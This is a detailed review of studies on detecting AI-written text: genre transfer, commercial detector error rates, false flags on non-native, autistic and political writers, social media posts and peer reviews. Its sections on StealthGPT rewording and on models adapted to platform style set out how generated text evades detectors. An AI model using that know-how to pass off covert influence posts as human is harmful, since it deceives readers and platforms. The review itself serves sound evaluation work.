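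The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.80 when the classifier had not been trained on the collection it was tested on. The score rose slightly for scientific writing, from 0.91 to 0.93, but fell from 0.93 to 0.70 for five-sentence stories from the ROCStories collection.

Genre labels alone don't predict these losses well. The score on a second story collection, WritingPrompts, fell only from 0.96 to 0.88. Scores fell by 4 points on one news collection and by 20 on another. The three largest losses were all on collections of short texts, so length may explain part of the pattern.

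Some of the loss comes from a misplaced threshold. El Attar and colleagues also trained Longformer, a neural classifier, on all ten collections and tested it on unfamiliar kinds of text by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its macro F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.70, but its AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.89. The classifier still ranked most machine texts above most human ones, but its original threshold no longer separated them as well.

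The most consistent clue in the study was lexical richness, or how varied a text's vocabulary is, but even this depends on the comparison texts. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, cites two earlier papers in which the choice of human writers changed whether AI or human text had the more varied vocabulary. It also notes that papers on such features almost never report what happens when the genre or the writer's level of preparation changes.

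In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) studied why detectors transfer poorly across four domains, seven models and six ways of prompting. For some detectors and test conditions, accuracy was linked to how much features such as tense and pronoun use differed between the training and test texts. A detector trained on past-tense, third-person news could plausibly have trouble with first-person reviews for this reason.

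Detectors can transfer very well within a genre. Gehring and Paaßen's RoBERTa classifier reached an AUC of 0.998 on unfamiliar essay collections when separating student essays from essays a model had written from the task description alone. Adapting a detector to a new genre may also require little data. The linear probes of Quaremba and colleagues came close to their best performance with fewer than 100 training examples.

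### Commercial detectors in six genres

Jabarian and Imas ran one of the broadest tests of commercial detectors across genres. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and had each of four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a counterpart of similar length to every passage. They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open RoBERTa detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output.

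The table shows the results at the thresholds that maximize the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates in each genre. The last three columns give the lowest and highest shares of machine text missed across the four models.

| Genre (human passages) | Average words | Pangram, false positives | GPTZero, false positives | Originality.ai, false positives | Pangram, missed | GPTZero, missed | Originality.ai, missed |
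|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (200) | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0–0.5% | 0.5–5.0% | 0–1.6% |
| Restaurant reviews (100) | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0–2.0% | 2.0–7.0% | 0–4.5% |
| Blogs (200) | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% |
| News (300) | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0–0.3% | 0–1.7% | 0–1.0% |
| Résumés (192) | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Novels (1,000) | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |

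The open RoBERTa detector did much worse, wrongly flagging 31% to 78% of human passages depending on the genre. The error rates by genre are the same in the August 2025 version of Jabarian and Imas's paper and the September version from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Errors were most common in reviews, but reviews were also the shortest texts, so this test can't separate the effect of genre from that of length. The results for novels may be too favourable because the human excerpts came from books published before 2000, so a detector could partly be separating old prose from modern prose. Some excerpts also contained no full stops, which could give a detector another clue unrelated to machine writing.

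The detectors also differed in how much AI-written text they missed when false positives were limited to 0.5%. With a single threshold for all genres, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of any model's passages, and Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero missed every passage, because its false-positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and fell below 0.5% only when the threshold was so high that it flagged nothing.

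Jabarian and Imas ran a separate test on passages of fewer than 50 words, leaving out Originality.ai because it did not score some of the texts. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human passages in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. Pangram missed no more than 7% of machine passages in reviews and blogs, but 22% of news passages by Claude Opus 4. GPTZero missed 44% of those news passages.

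The news figures are weak evidence. They are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that there were only nine passages per model. The samples for the other genres were small too, with about 30 restaurant reviews. The short machine texts may also have been unusually easy to recognise. One example in the appendix is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a joke, which reads like a chatbot's reply rather than a post by a member of the public.

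The last test used StealthGPT, a tool that rewords machine text to avoid detection. Pangram still detected every reworded novel excerpt and résumé, and it missed at most 5% of the texts in any other genre. Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%, depending on the genre. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%, and more than half in most genres.

### Independent tests and newer models

The research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors on 2026 models, using the detector versions available that June. It collected 495 human passages by 99 established writers, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote some passages from a short prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. For the other passages, the model read five passages by one of the writers and imitated that writer's style.

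Nearly all passages written from short prompts were easy to detect. Of 297 such passages, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Imitation was harder to detect, especially in scientific writing:

| Detector | Human text flagged: blogs | Human text flagged: fiction | Human text flagged: scientific | Imitations missed: blogs | Imitations missed: fiction | Imitations missed: scientific |
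|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 1% | 10% | 1% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

All passages were about 500 words long, so length doesn't explain these differences. The most likely explanation is that scientific conventions already restrict how people write, and a few examples are enough to bring a model's writing close to those conventions. But the detectors caught nearly all scientific text generated from short prompts, so predictable human writing wasn't enough to make AI text hard to detect, and the model's output also had to differ from its default style.

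The results also varied by model. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations but 12% of Claude's, although each figure comes from only 33 passages. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI-written, but Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted as false positives. The risk was higher per applicant than per essay, because applicants submit several essays and any of them can be falsely flagged.

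*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors flagged 9–15% of recent original academic abstracts, with higher rates outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Some of these flags may have been correct, since researchers may have used AI for some of the abstracts. After AI refined the originals, Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of fully AI-written versions that a tool had reworded to sound human.

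That last result is almost the reverse of what Jabarian and Imas found for Pangram and StealthGPT. The genre, the rewording method and the detector version all differed, so success against one tool is a poor guide to success against the next. The University of Florida (2026) similarly reports that its own researchers made a simple change to a language model that left commercial detectors almost unable to tell its text from human writing. *Spotlights and Blindspots* (2026) tested 15 detection models from six systems on seven English test sets and three sets of creative human writing, and no system did best on all of them.

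The three largest of these comparisons, by Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and El Attar and colleagues, all included fiction but not poetry.

### Differences between human writers

Human writing also varies within a genre, so a detector with a low average false-positive rate can still have a high rate for some writers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) examined 135,389 documents by non-native English writers from 2018 to 2025, each in its original and professionally edited versions. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the authors, and most were academic papers or application essays. Each pair had the same writer and content, so differences in a detector's scores could be attributed mainly to the editing.

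Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors on originals from before 2023, which they treated as human-written. False-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for log-rank, a simple token statistic. The other three simple token statistics flagged more than 99% of the documents. Among the trained detectors, RoBERTa flagged 93%, RADAR 88% and MAGE 17%. Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector that compares a text's probability with that of likely alternatives, flagged 25%.

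This range mostly reflects poor calibration. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 for all of them, although 0.5 has no particular meaning for a statistic such as log-rank. When Janga and Zhan set thresholds on human text, log-rank had a false-positive rate of about 5%. Binoculars' rate of 0.0% doesn't show that it is a good detector, because the study included no machine texts and a detector that never flags anything would get the same result. The study also left out commercial detectors.

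Editing lowered MAGE's false-positive rate from 17% to 8% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25% to 32%. More extensive editing tended to push each detector's scores further in the same direction, although the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in scores. Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes word choices more predictable, which raises the scores of statistical detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT, while trained detectors such as MAGE rely on other patterns.

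Editing by a native speaker did not lower the academic manuscripts' scores on statistical detectors. This complicates the common explanation that detectors flag non-native writers because their English is simple and predictable. In a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues on English-test essays, however, the average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12% after an AI revised the essays, according to Schnell. The two studies used different genres and different detectors, so the disadvantage for non-native writers may depend on both.

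Text length may also affect this disadvantage. Chambers and Kelley (2026) mention in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words.

Autistic writers have often claimed from experience that detectors are more likely to flag their work. Chambers and Kelley tested this by running the old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums with similar personal stories. Posts in the autism forums were shorter on average, so they repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five flags per 1,000 posts.

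The difference was statistically significant, but its cause is unclear. Posts from the autism forums were slightly less predictable on average, which should have made them look more human. The researchers inferred group membership from the forum, so the groups also differed in topic, and some of the later posts may have been machine-written. The result may not hold for current detectors.

The political views expressed in a text could also affect detection. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues) found that detectors produced considerable false positives on real online text and flagged liberal political discourse more often.

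Garland shows how a small group of writers can raise the average false-positive rate. Suppose the total variation distance between a student's writing and machine text is 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine text must flag at least 75% of that student's work, because the two rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points. If 10% of students write this way, the average false-positive rate is at least 7.5%, or 750 false accusations per 10,000 honest essays, even if the detector never flags anyone else.

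The same bound applies to the pooled texts of a group, such as students with the same first language. The group's average false-positive rate is at least the detector's true-positive rate minus the distance between the group's writing and machine text. The 0.05 distance in the example is illustrative, and Epoch AI's results suggest that real distances can be large for some writers. Pangram caught all the passages from short prompts and flagged none of the human ones, which would be very unlikely if many of the human authors wrote much like the models. But they were established writers, and the result may not hold for second-language students summarising a set article.

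Garland recommends that universities check false-positive rates separately for each group of students and each type of task. If a classifier struggles to separate a group's writing from machine text, that is a warning sign that the two are similar, but not proof, because a better classifier might tell them apart.

### Thresholds for each genre

The results for Originality.ai strongly support setting a separate threshold for each genre. With one threshold for all genres, it missed 23% of passages by Claude Opus 4 at a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. With genre-specific thresholds, it missed only about 0.8% of that model's passages at about the same average false-positive rate, weighted by the number of passages. Its best threshold was 0.003 for novels but 0.72 for résumés.

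The benefit would be smaller in practice, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same texts they used to measure the error rates. They also apparently chose them separately for each model, which is impossible when the source of a text is unknown. When a detector separates two groups almost perfectly, many thresholds work about equally well, so even large differences between the best thresholds may matter little. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, but with a threshold of 0.5 in every genre, it flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of machine passages, depending on the model.

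Epoch AI's test found a similar pattern for Originality.ai, whose false flags were mostly in fiction and whose misses were most common in scientific writing. This could be because the detector gives fiction higher scores than scientific writing, whether a human or an AI wrote the text. If so, a higher threshold for fiction and a lower one for scientific writing would reduce the more common error in each.

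The main objection to setting a separate detection threshold for each genre is that much text has no clear genre. A newsletter may combine a restaurant review with the story of a divorce, and a news site may print a press release almost unchanged. A correct genre label can also be too broad, as the two news collections of El Attar and colleagues show. Writers who want to avoid detection can also choose a format with a more lenient threshold.

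Visokay and colleagues avoid genre labels by correcting for properties that software can read directly, such as a page's length, its type of web address and how well connected its site is. For example, an open version of Pangram had fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. This approach works well for estimating how much text is machine-written across many pages, but it is less precise for a single page because .com sites publish many genres, from recipes to annual reports.

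Separate thresholds also require a lot of human text. Each threshold needs at least 99 human passages for a 1% false positive rate, so six genres with six length bands each would need at least 3,564. Setting separate thresholds for different groups of writers would multiply that number again.

When the genre is uncertain, an operator can use the strictest threshold among the plausible genres. This protects human writers in all of them, but it can miss much more AI-written text. Originality.ai's strictest threshold of the six was 0.72, for résumés. With a threshold of 0.7 in every genre, the detector missed 40% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

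## Informal writing on social media

Informality is easy to confuse with length and genre, because much casual writing is short and much of it appears on social media. Few experiments vary informality alone. A short text can be formal, like "Your parcel will arrive tomorrow", and a rambling Reddit post about a divorce can be long and casual. Style also varies within a genre. Two reviews of the same restaurant can differ completely in style, and social media carries plenty of formal writing, such as the many posts about disasters that read like news headlines with a link attached.

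### Two opposite effects

Casual human writing tends to be unpredictable, which makes a statistical detector more likely to classify it as human. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors, confirmed with the language model Llama 2 that human text in general is less predictable than machine text. Slang, misspellings and dropped words should increase that difference.

One typo can substantially change the average log-probability of a short post. If a ten-token post has an average of −3 and a misspelling replaces one token with another of probability 1/10,000 (a log-probability of about −9.2), the average falls to about −3.6. That shift of 0.6 is larger than the gap of 0.46 that Janga and Zhan measured between human and machine passages of 200 tokens.

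The DetectRL benchmark comes close to testing this effect separately from length and genre. Wu and colleagues found that small changes to the characters and words of human texts raised the AUC of statistical detectors by about 10% on average, while paraphrasing the human texts lowered it by about 8%. The changes were artificial, so they may not match how people really type.

The second effect makes machine text easier to detect, because a model asked to write casually tends to overdo it. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) compared human tweets with casual-style tweets on the same subjects generated by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. For each feature, it took the share of human–machine pairs in which the machine tweet had more of it and subtracted the share in which the human tweet had more. The difference was 0.92 for emoji, 0.60 for length and 0.26 for hashtags.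 The AUC is based on the same pairs, so ranking tweets by their number of emoji alone would give an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.80 for length and 0.63 for hashtags.

Human tweets had more links and mentions of other users. Machine tweets had more contractions, adverbs and verbs for inner states, which may be why such posts often sound evenly chatty. They also repeated words more, although some of that could be because they were longer.

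The two effects help different detectors, because a trained detector can use an emoji count, unlike a statistical one. On these tweets, Binoculars, a statistical detector, was right 65.0% of the time with a threshold set on similar tweets, while a trained classifier was right 99.9% of the time.

### When the generator has adapted to the platform

The 99.9% figure is for a model's default style. Dawkins and colleagues studied detection when someone running an influence operation has adapted the model to the way people write on the platform. They generated 505,159 English posts on 11 contested topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, using two OpenAI models, two of Meta's Llama models, and adapted versions of all four. For comparison, they took 1,000 human tweets per topic from before March 2022.

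The table gives the share of tweets classified correctly when GPT-4o wrote the AI tweets from a short description of a topic and a stance. Humans wrote half of the tweets in each test, so guessing would score 50%.

| Observer | Default GPT-4o | Adapted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier trained on the same generator's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Binoculars, threshold set on similar tweets | 65.0% | 49.1% |
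| GPTZero, off the shelf | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, off the shelf | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| OpenAI's older RoBERTa detector, off the shelf | 38.0% | 51.6% |
| ChatGPT Detector, off the shelf | 55.1% | 51.0% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Adaptation removed most of the stylistic differences. The score for emoji fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and the score for length from 0.60 to 0.08. The score for hashtags fell below zero, to −0.29, which means the adapted model used fewer hashtags than people did.

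GPTZero did well on the default tweets but no better than guessing on the adapted ones. Binoculars had the best result of any off-the-shelf tool on any adapted model, 61% on a version of Llama.

The human readers were 250 people recruited online, who made about 7,000 judgments of tweets. They did only slightly better than guessing on the adapted tweets. They scored 61.2% on the default tweets, which is perhaps more surprising, because counting emojis alone would have done better. Most readers either didn't notice this clue or didn't know what it meant.

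Dawkins and colleagues describe the adapted model's posts as virtually undetectable in a real-world scenario, which fits the off-the-shelf results but isn't a property of the text itself. The adapted tweets still differed from human ones in ways that a classifier with the right examples could partly learn. With equal numbers of human and machine tweets, an accuracy of 71.6% on single tweets means that the true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by 43 percentage points. The total variation distance between the two sources was therefore at least about 0.43, sampling error aside.

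A difference of that size is still too small to judge single posts reliably. If the classifier misclassified human-written and machine-written posts at the same rate, and 2% of posts were machine-written, only about one in twenty flagged posts would be machine-written.

The study covers English tweets and two families of models that are now old. Dawkins and colleagues knew of no earlier research on detecting text from adapted models, but a few months before, *Unmasking the Imposters* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) had examined how such adaptation affects the detection of machine-written tweets.

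### What the defender has to know

The classifier in the first row of the table was trained on labelled tweets written by the same model it was tested on. Platforms rarely have this advantage, because the operator of a covert campaign has no reason to publish an adapted model.

Dawkins and colleagues tested how much it helps to know the exact generator by training the same kind of classifier on other models' tweets. Classifiers trained on default models labeled 50% to 51% of the adapted GPT-4o test set correctly. Those trained on other adapted models got 60% to 69% right, compared with 72% for one trained on adapted GPT-4o itself. The researchers conclude that detection isn't feasible without the exact generator. That seems right for the statistical detectors, since none of the scoring models they tried gave Fast-DetectGPT an AUC above 0.56 on adapted GPT-4o. The conclusion is too strong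 for trained classifiers, because training on a different adapted model still gave much of the advantage. However, all the adapted models had learned from the same human tweets, and a real defender couldn't count on that overlap.

How easily AI-written informal text can be detected depends on the generator and the detector, rather than on informality itself. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open models imitate real users in Telegram and Reddit discussions in 17 languages. Off-the-shelf detectors had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.70 on the imitations, while a classifier trained on such text reached 0.97.

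In their data, the choice of training examples also affected detection more than message length did. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those above 150. A similar classifier trained on a different social media collection had an AUC of only 0.63 on the shortest messages and 0.79 on the longest.

The advantage shrank on posts from outside the experiment. On Fox8-23, a collection of tweets by real bot accounts, the same classifier's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.71. Researchers had found those bots because some of their posts revealed that they were automated, so better-run bots may be even harder to detect. Pooling an account's messages improves detection a great deal, but that is a different task from judging a single post.

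The performance of OSM-Det, an open detector trained on English social media posts, depends heavily on the test data. Trokhymovych and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.999 on data like its training data, 0.62 on the real bot posts and 0.60 on their own multilingual imitations. On short posts about disasters, its AUC was 0.52.

For *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) took 3,000 human posts about nine disasters and had an adapted open model write new posts from the same facts. They tested fourteen combinations of detection method and language model without retraining. The AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. Twelve of the fourteen were below 0.5, so those twelve tended to rank the machine posts as more human than the human ones.

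This is the opposite of what we would expect if casual writing is unpredictable. A likely reason is that many of the human posts weren't very casual. One gives the number of victims of an earthquake in Mexico, followed by two links. Such a sentence can be written in only a limited number of ways, and in 7% of cases the machine's post was identical to a lightly proofread version of the human one, so no detector could tell those two texts apart.

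Retraining OSM-Det's final layer on posts about other disasters raised its AUC to 0.82. Zhou and Zhan then checked what it had learned. Their data cleaning had left a stray retweet marker in 11% of the machine posts and none of the human ones. In addition, 43% of the original human posts mentioned another user, compared with 6% of the machine posts written from the same facts. A classifier given only seven such surface features reached an AUC of 0.78 on those two groups. When Zhou and Zhan removed the markers, mentions, hashtags, links and dashes and repeated the retraining, the detector's AUC on the same two groups fell from 0.73 to 0.59.

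Some of these features are real habits of human users, so a detector can reasonably use them. But a stray retweet marker is an artifact of one dataset, and a detector that relies on it will fail elsewhere. The high score of Trokhymovych and colleagues' classifier may also depend on its dataset, since links were about seven times as common in the real messages as in the imitations.

Companies can keep collecting new examples, but only after the generators are in use. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a system, deployed at large scale, that gathers posts continuously but "remains reactive to emerging generators".

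### How well models imitate everyday writers

Models are still poor at copying how particular people write, which is one objection to this pessimism. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models a few texts by one of 400 ordinary authors and asked them to write another in the same style. Software that judges whether two texts have the same author accepted at least 95% of the imitated news articles and emails as the original author's work, but 50% to 66% of the forum posts and only 17% to 21% of the blog posts, depending on the model.

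Informal writing does seem harder to imitate, but by less than the gap between news articles and blogs suggests. The software accepted 93% to 94% of the models' news articles even when the models were given no examples of the author's writing, probably because journalists tend to return to the same subjects. For blogs, providing examples roughly doubled the acceptance rate, from 8–10% to 17–21%.

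Most of the imitations also failed to pass as human. GPTZero labelled fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's imitated forum and blog posts as human, and about 20% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. But in a follow-up with three models, choosing different examples raised the share of forum posts that passed from 11% to 52%.

Newer models did little better in a stricter test. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six models available in January 2026 could write product reviews in the style of 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen because their style was consistent. An imitation succeeded if it was as close to the reviewer's real texts as two texts by the same person usually are to each other. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts and the other five models in 0% to 2.5%.

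Even Gemini's success came partly from copying. With each of the two prompts, its reviews had about 700 exact sentence matches with the originals, although one prompt included an instruction not to copy. Two sets of reviews by the same human authors had 58 such matches with each other. Reviewers whose texts varied more were harder to imitate, but an unusual style did not reliably protect against imitation.

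Gupta and Ishihara also trained a simple classifier on word counts to tell the six models and the human reviewers apart. It recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. But its most useful words include "I've", "it's" and "don't" twice each, which suggests that it treated straight and curly apostrophes as different words. If so, it relied partly on typography, which is easy to change. Trokhymovych and colleagues removed most such differences from their data for that reason.

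The Decoder's *Making AI sound human comes at the cost of meaning, researchers show* reports that a trained classifier could tell machine-written social media responses from human ones with 70% to 80% accuracy, which suggests that AI imitates human responses imperfectly.

These results show that models leave traces, but they only partly answer Dawkins and colleagues. An authorship test measures whether a post passes as the work of a particular reviewer, and an influence operation usually doesn't need to sound like a particular person. A post that fails the test could still pass as the work of some other reviewer. The two imitation studies also relied on prompts alone and used texts much longer than a tweet, both of which favour the detector. Their results are compatible with the 71.6% for adapted GPT-4o, because finding the traces in a single short post takes examples that the defender may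 not have.

### False alarms on human posts

Nearly every flag on posts from before language models could write convincingly must be wrong, so these posts offer a simple way to measure false positives. Dutta and colleagues audited detectors this way on political comments from Reddit and from the YouTube channels of three American news networks. They describe the comments as dating from before 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2, although their tables are labelled "2019". Machine-written comments would have been rare in either case. The audit excluded comments of 50 tokens or fewer, on which the detectors had been even less reliable.

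The table shows the share of these human comments that each detector flagged. RADAR and Binoculars ran as their developers released them. Ghostbuster and RAIDAR used thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on their original test data. RAIDAR has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much the text changes.

| Detector | Democrats forum | Republican forum | BlackPeopleTwitter forum | CNN | MSNBC | Fox News |
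|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% | 72.9% | 66.0% | 69.2% | 65.6% |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% | 12.5% | 17.3% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% | 8.7% | 13.9% | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% | 21.4% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate produced rates of 9% to 21% on social media. RADAR did far worse, as it had in Park and colleagues' study of academic prose by non-native writers.

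These results can be consistent with the idea that casual human writing looks human, because that effect concerns predictability, and RADAR and RAIDAR rely on other signals. The effect also concerns how texts rank, while a false-positive rate depends on the chosen threshold. Informal writing doesn't always cause false alarms, since GPTZero labelled all of the human Reddit posts and 99.5% of the human blog posts in Wang and colleagues' study as human. Dutta and colleagues tested no commercial detectors, so their conclusion that detectors aren't ready for real-world use applies most clearly to the open ones they ran.

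They also conclude that detectors flag liberal discussion slightly more often than conservative discussion, but the evidence is mixed. RADAR and RAIDAR flagged comments in the Democrats forum clearly more often than in the Republican one. Binoculars flagged the two forums at almost the same rate, and Ghostbuster flagged the Republican forum somewhat more often. On YouTube, all three detectors flagged MSNBC comments more often than Fox News comments, but for two of them the margins of error overlapped. Ghostbuster and RAIDAR flagged CNN comments less often than Fox News comments.

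The cause of any real gap is unknown. The audit didn't match comments for length, topic or formality, and people who comment on a channel's videos don't necessarily share its politics. A forum with longer or more carefully written comments could produce the same pattern even if no detector responded to political views.

The results for minority groups are similarly uneven. RADAR and Binoculars flagged comments from BlackPeopleTwitter, a forum centred on posts by Black Twitter users, more often than those from either party's forum, but RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged them least. Results were more consistent for YouTube comments about LGBTQ+ people, which RADAR, Ghostbuster and RAIDAR all flagged more often than each channel's general comments. Ghostbuster flagged 27% to 30% of them, compared with 17% to 21% of the general comments. This sample had only 1,651 comments across two years and three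 channels.

Dutta and colleagues tried to reduce false positives by adding wrongly flagged human posts to RAIDAR's training data and repeating the process. The false-positive rate fell from 14.8% to 9.3% on Fox News comments but only from 16.9% to 15.3% on MSNBC comments, so the gap between the two channels grew from 2 to 6 percentage points.

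## Replies and conversations

Many informal messages are replies, and these may be especially hard to recognise as machine-written. They are usually short, the message they answer supplies the topic and much of the wording, and readers tend to consider whether a reply fits before they consider who wrote it. But the earlier message may also help detection. A detector that has it can estimate how a language model would have answered, and a mismatch between the two messages can be a clue that a standalone post doesn't offer.

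### Why replies may be harder to detect

The claim about length has the most support. In the threads that Trokhymovych and colleagues studied, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.615 on messages of up to 50 characters, 0.671 on those of 50 to 150, and 0.780 on longer ones. But a short standalone post would be just as hard to classify, and some replies, such as answers on question-and-answer sites, can run to several paragraphs.

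The earlier message can make detection harder in two ways. It can leave little choice of wording. If someone asks when a shop closes, a person and a model with the right information will both answer "at six". It can also make a machine's reply look less predictable than it was. If someone asks how to get from Leith to the airport, a model's answer will probably mention Leith, the airport and a tram. A statistical detector that is given the answer without the question assigns these words a low probability, so the answer looks more human.

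Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, tried to measure this second effect. They had Llama 2, a model from 2023, summarise news articles, then ran ten statistical detectors on the summaries, with and without access to the prompt, which contained the article. Adding the prompt raised the AUC of the log-likelihood detector from 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.998, and that of Binoculars from 0.877 to 0.999.

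Gains this large are unrealistic, because the researchers added the prompt only when scoring machine texts. A human summary also becomes more predictable when the detector has the article it summarises. A fair test would give the detector the article for both human and machine summaries, as would happen on a platform where everyone can read the post above a comment.

The claim about readers is largely an assumption. People have little reason to wonder who wrote a comment that makes sense, but a conversation can also reveal that a machine is writing. *The Collective Turing Test*, in which people compared real Reddit threads with generated ones, started from the expectation that longer threads would be easier to judge because they offer more chances to notice inconsistencies.

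### Detectors that use the earlier message

In principle, the earlier message can't make the best possible detector worse, and it can make it much better. Suppose there are only two replies, "Thanks" and "Really?". After a compliment, people write "Thanks" 80% of the time and a machine writes it 20% of the time. After a surprising claim, these percentages are reversed. If compliments and surprising claims are equally common, people and the machine each write "Thanks" half of the time overall, so a detector given only the reply can do no better than guess. With the earlier message, the total variation distance between human and machine replies is 0.6, and the best detector is wrong 20% of the time.

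If people and machines reply to the same mix of messages, the distance between human and machine replies, taking the earlier message into account, is the average of the distances for each message. That average is never smaller than the distance between the two sets of replies when they are pooled across messages. A real detector may still fail to use the earlier message well.

Peer reviews offer a good test, because a review responds to a manuscript that can be given to the detector. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models write reviews of the same papers. They calculated the probability of each review twice, once on its own and once after the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. Unlike Taguchi and colleagues, they did this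 for both human and machine reviews. They set thresholds that gave no false positives on a separate set of human reviews.

The table shows results for the harder part of the collection, in which five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote reviews from varied prompts. "Polished" reviews are human reviews that a model edited for grammar and clarity, which many conferences allow.

| Detector | Caught: basic prompt | Caught: elaborate prompt | Caught: model expanded human key points | Flagged: polished human reviews | Flagged: unedited human reviews |
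|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 46.0% | 40.9% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log-likelihood with paper | 59.8% | 50.5% | 43.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with paper | 75.3% | 73.9% | 68.2% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars with paper | 20.5% | 20.0% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Pangram, without paper | 97.0% | 99.3% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

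Adding the reviewed paper as context improved log-likelihood by 10 to 14 percentage points and Fast-DetectGPT by 3 to 6, but it didn't help Binoculars. False positives also rose, especially on polished reviews, so part of the gain may reflect a more lenient threshold. Pangram, without the paper, did far better than any of them. For reviews of about 350 words, a stronger detector mattered more than the context, although the study didn't test a detector as strong as Pangram with the context added.

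#### Comparing a reply with a model's answer

Another approach is to have a model answer the same message and compare its answer with the suspect reply. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) applies this to peer reviews with a method called Anchor. Anchor converts the suspect review and a machine-written review of the same paper into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It flags the suspect review if the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, exceeds a threshold.

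When the suspect model is unknown, Anchor uses reference reviews from several models and flags a review that is close enough to any of them. Each added reference gives a human review another chance of a false match, so the threshold has to account for the number of references. *Sem-Detect* argues that because Anchor represents a whole review as a single list of numbers, it has trouble distinguishing a human review that shares some points with the reference from one written entirely by a machine.

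Saha and colleagues tested the approach with 45 reference reviews per paper, from three models. A classifier that used the similarities caught 89% to 99% of machine reviews, depending on the similarity measure and prompt type. It also flagged 2% to 4% of unedited human reviews and 4% to 8% of polished ones. At a conference with 75,000 human reviews, even the 2% rate would produce 1,500 false flags. The three models that wrote the references had also written some of the reviews in the collection, an advantage a conference organiser might not have.

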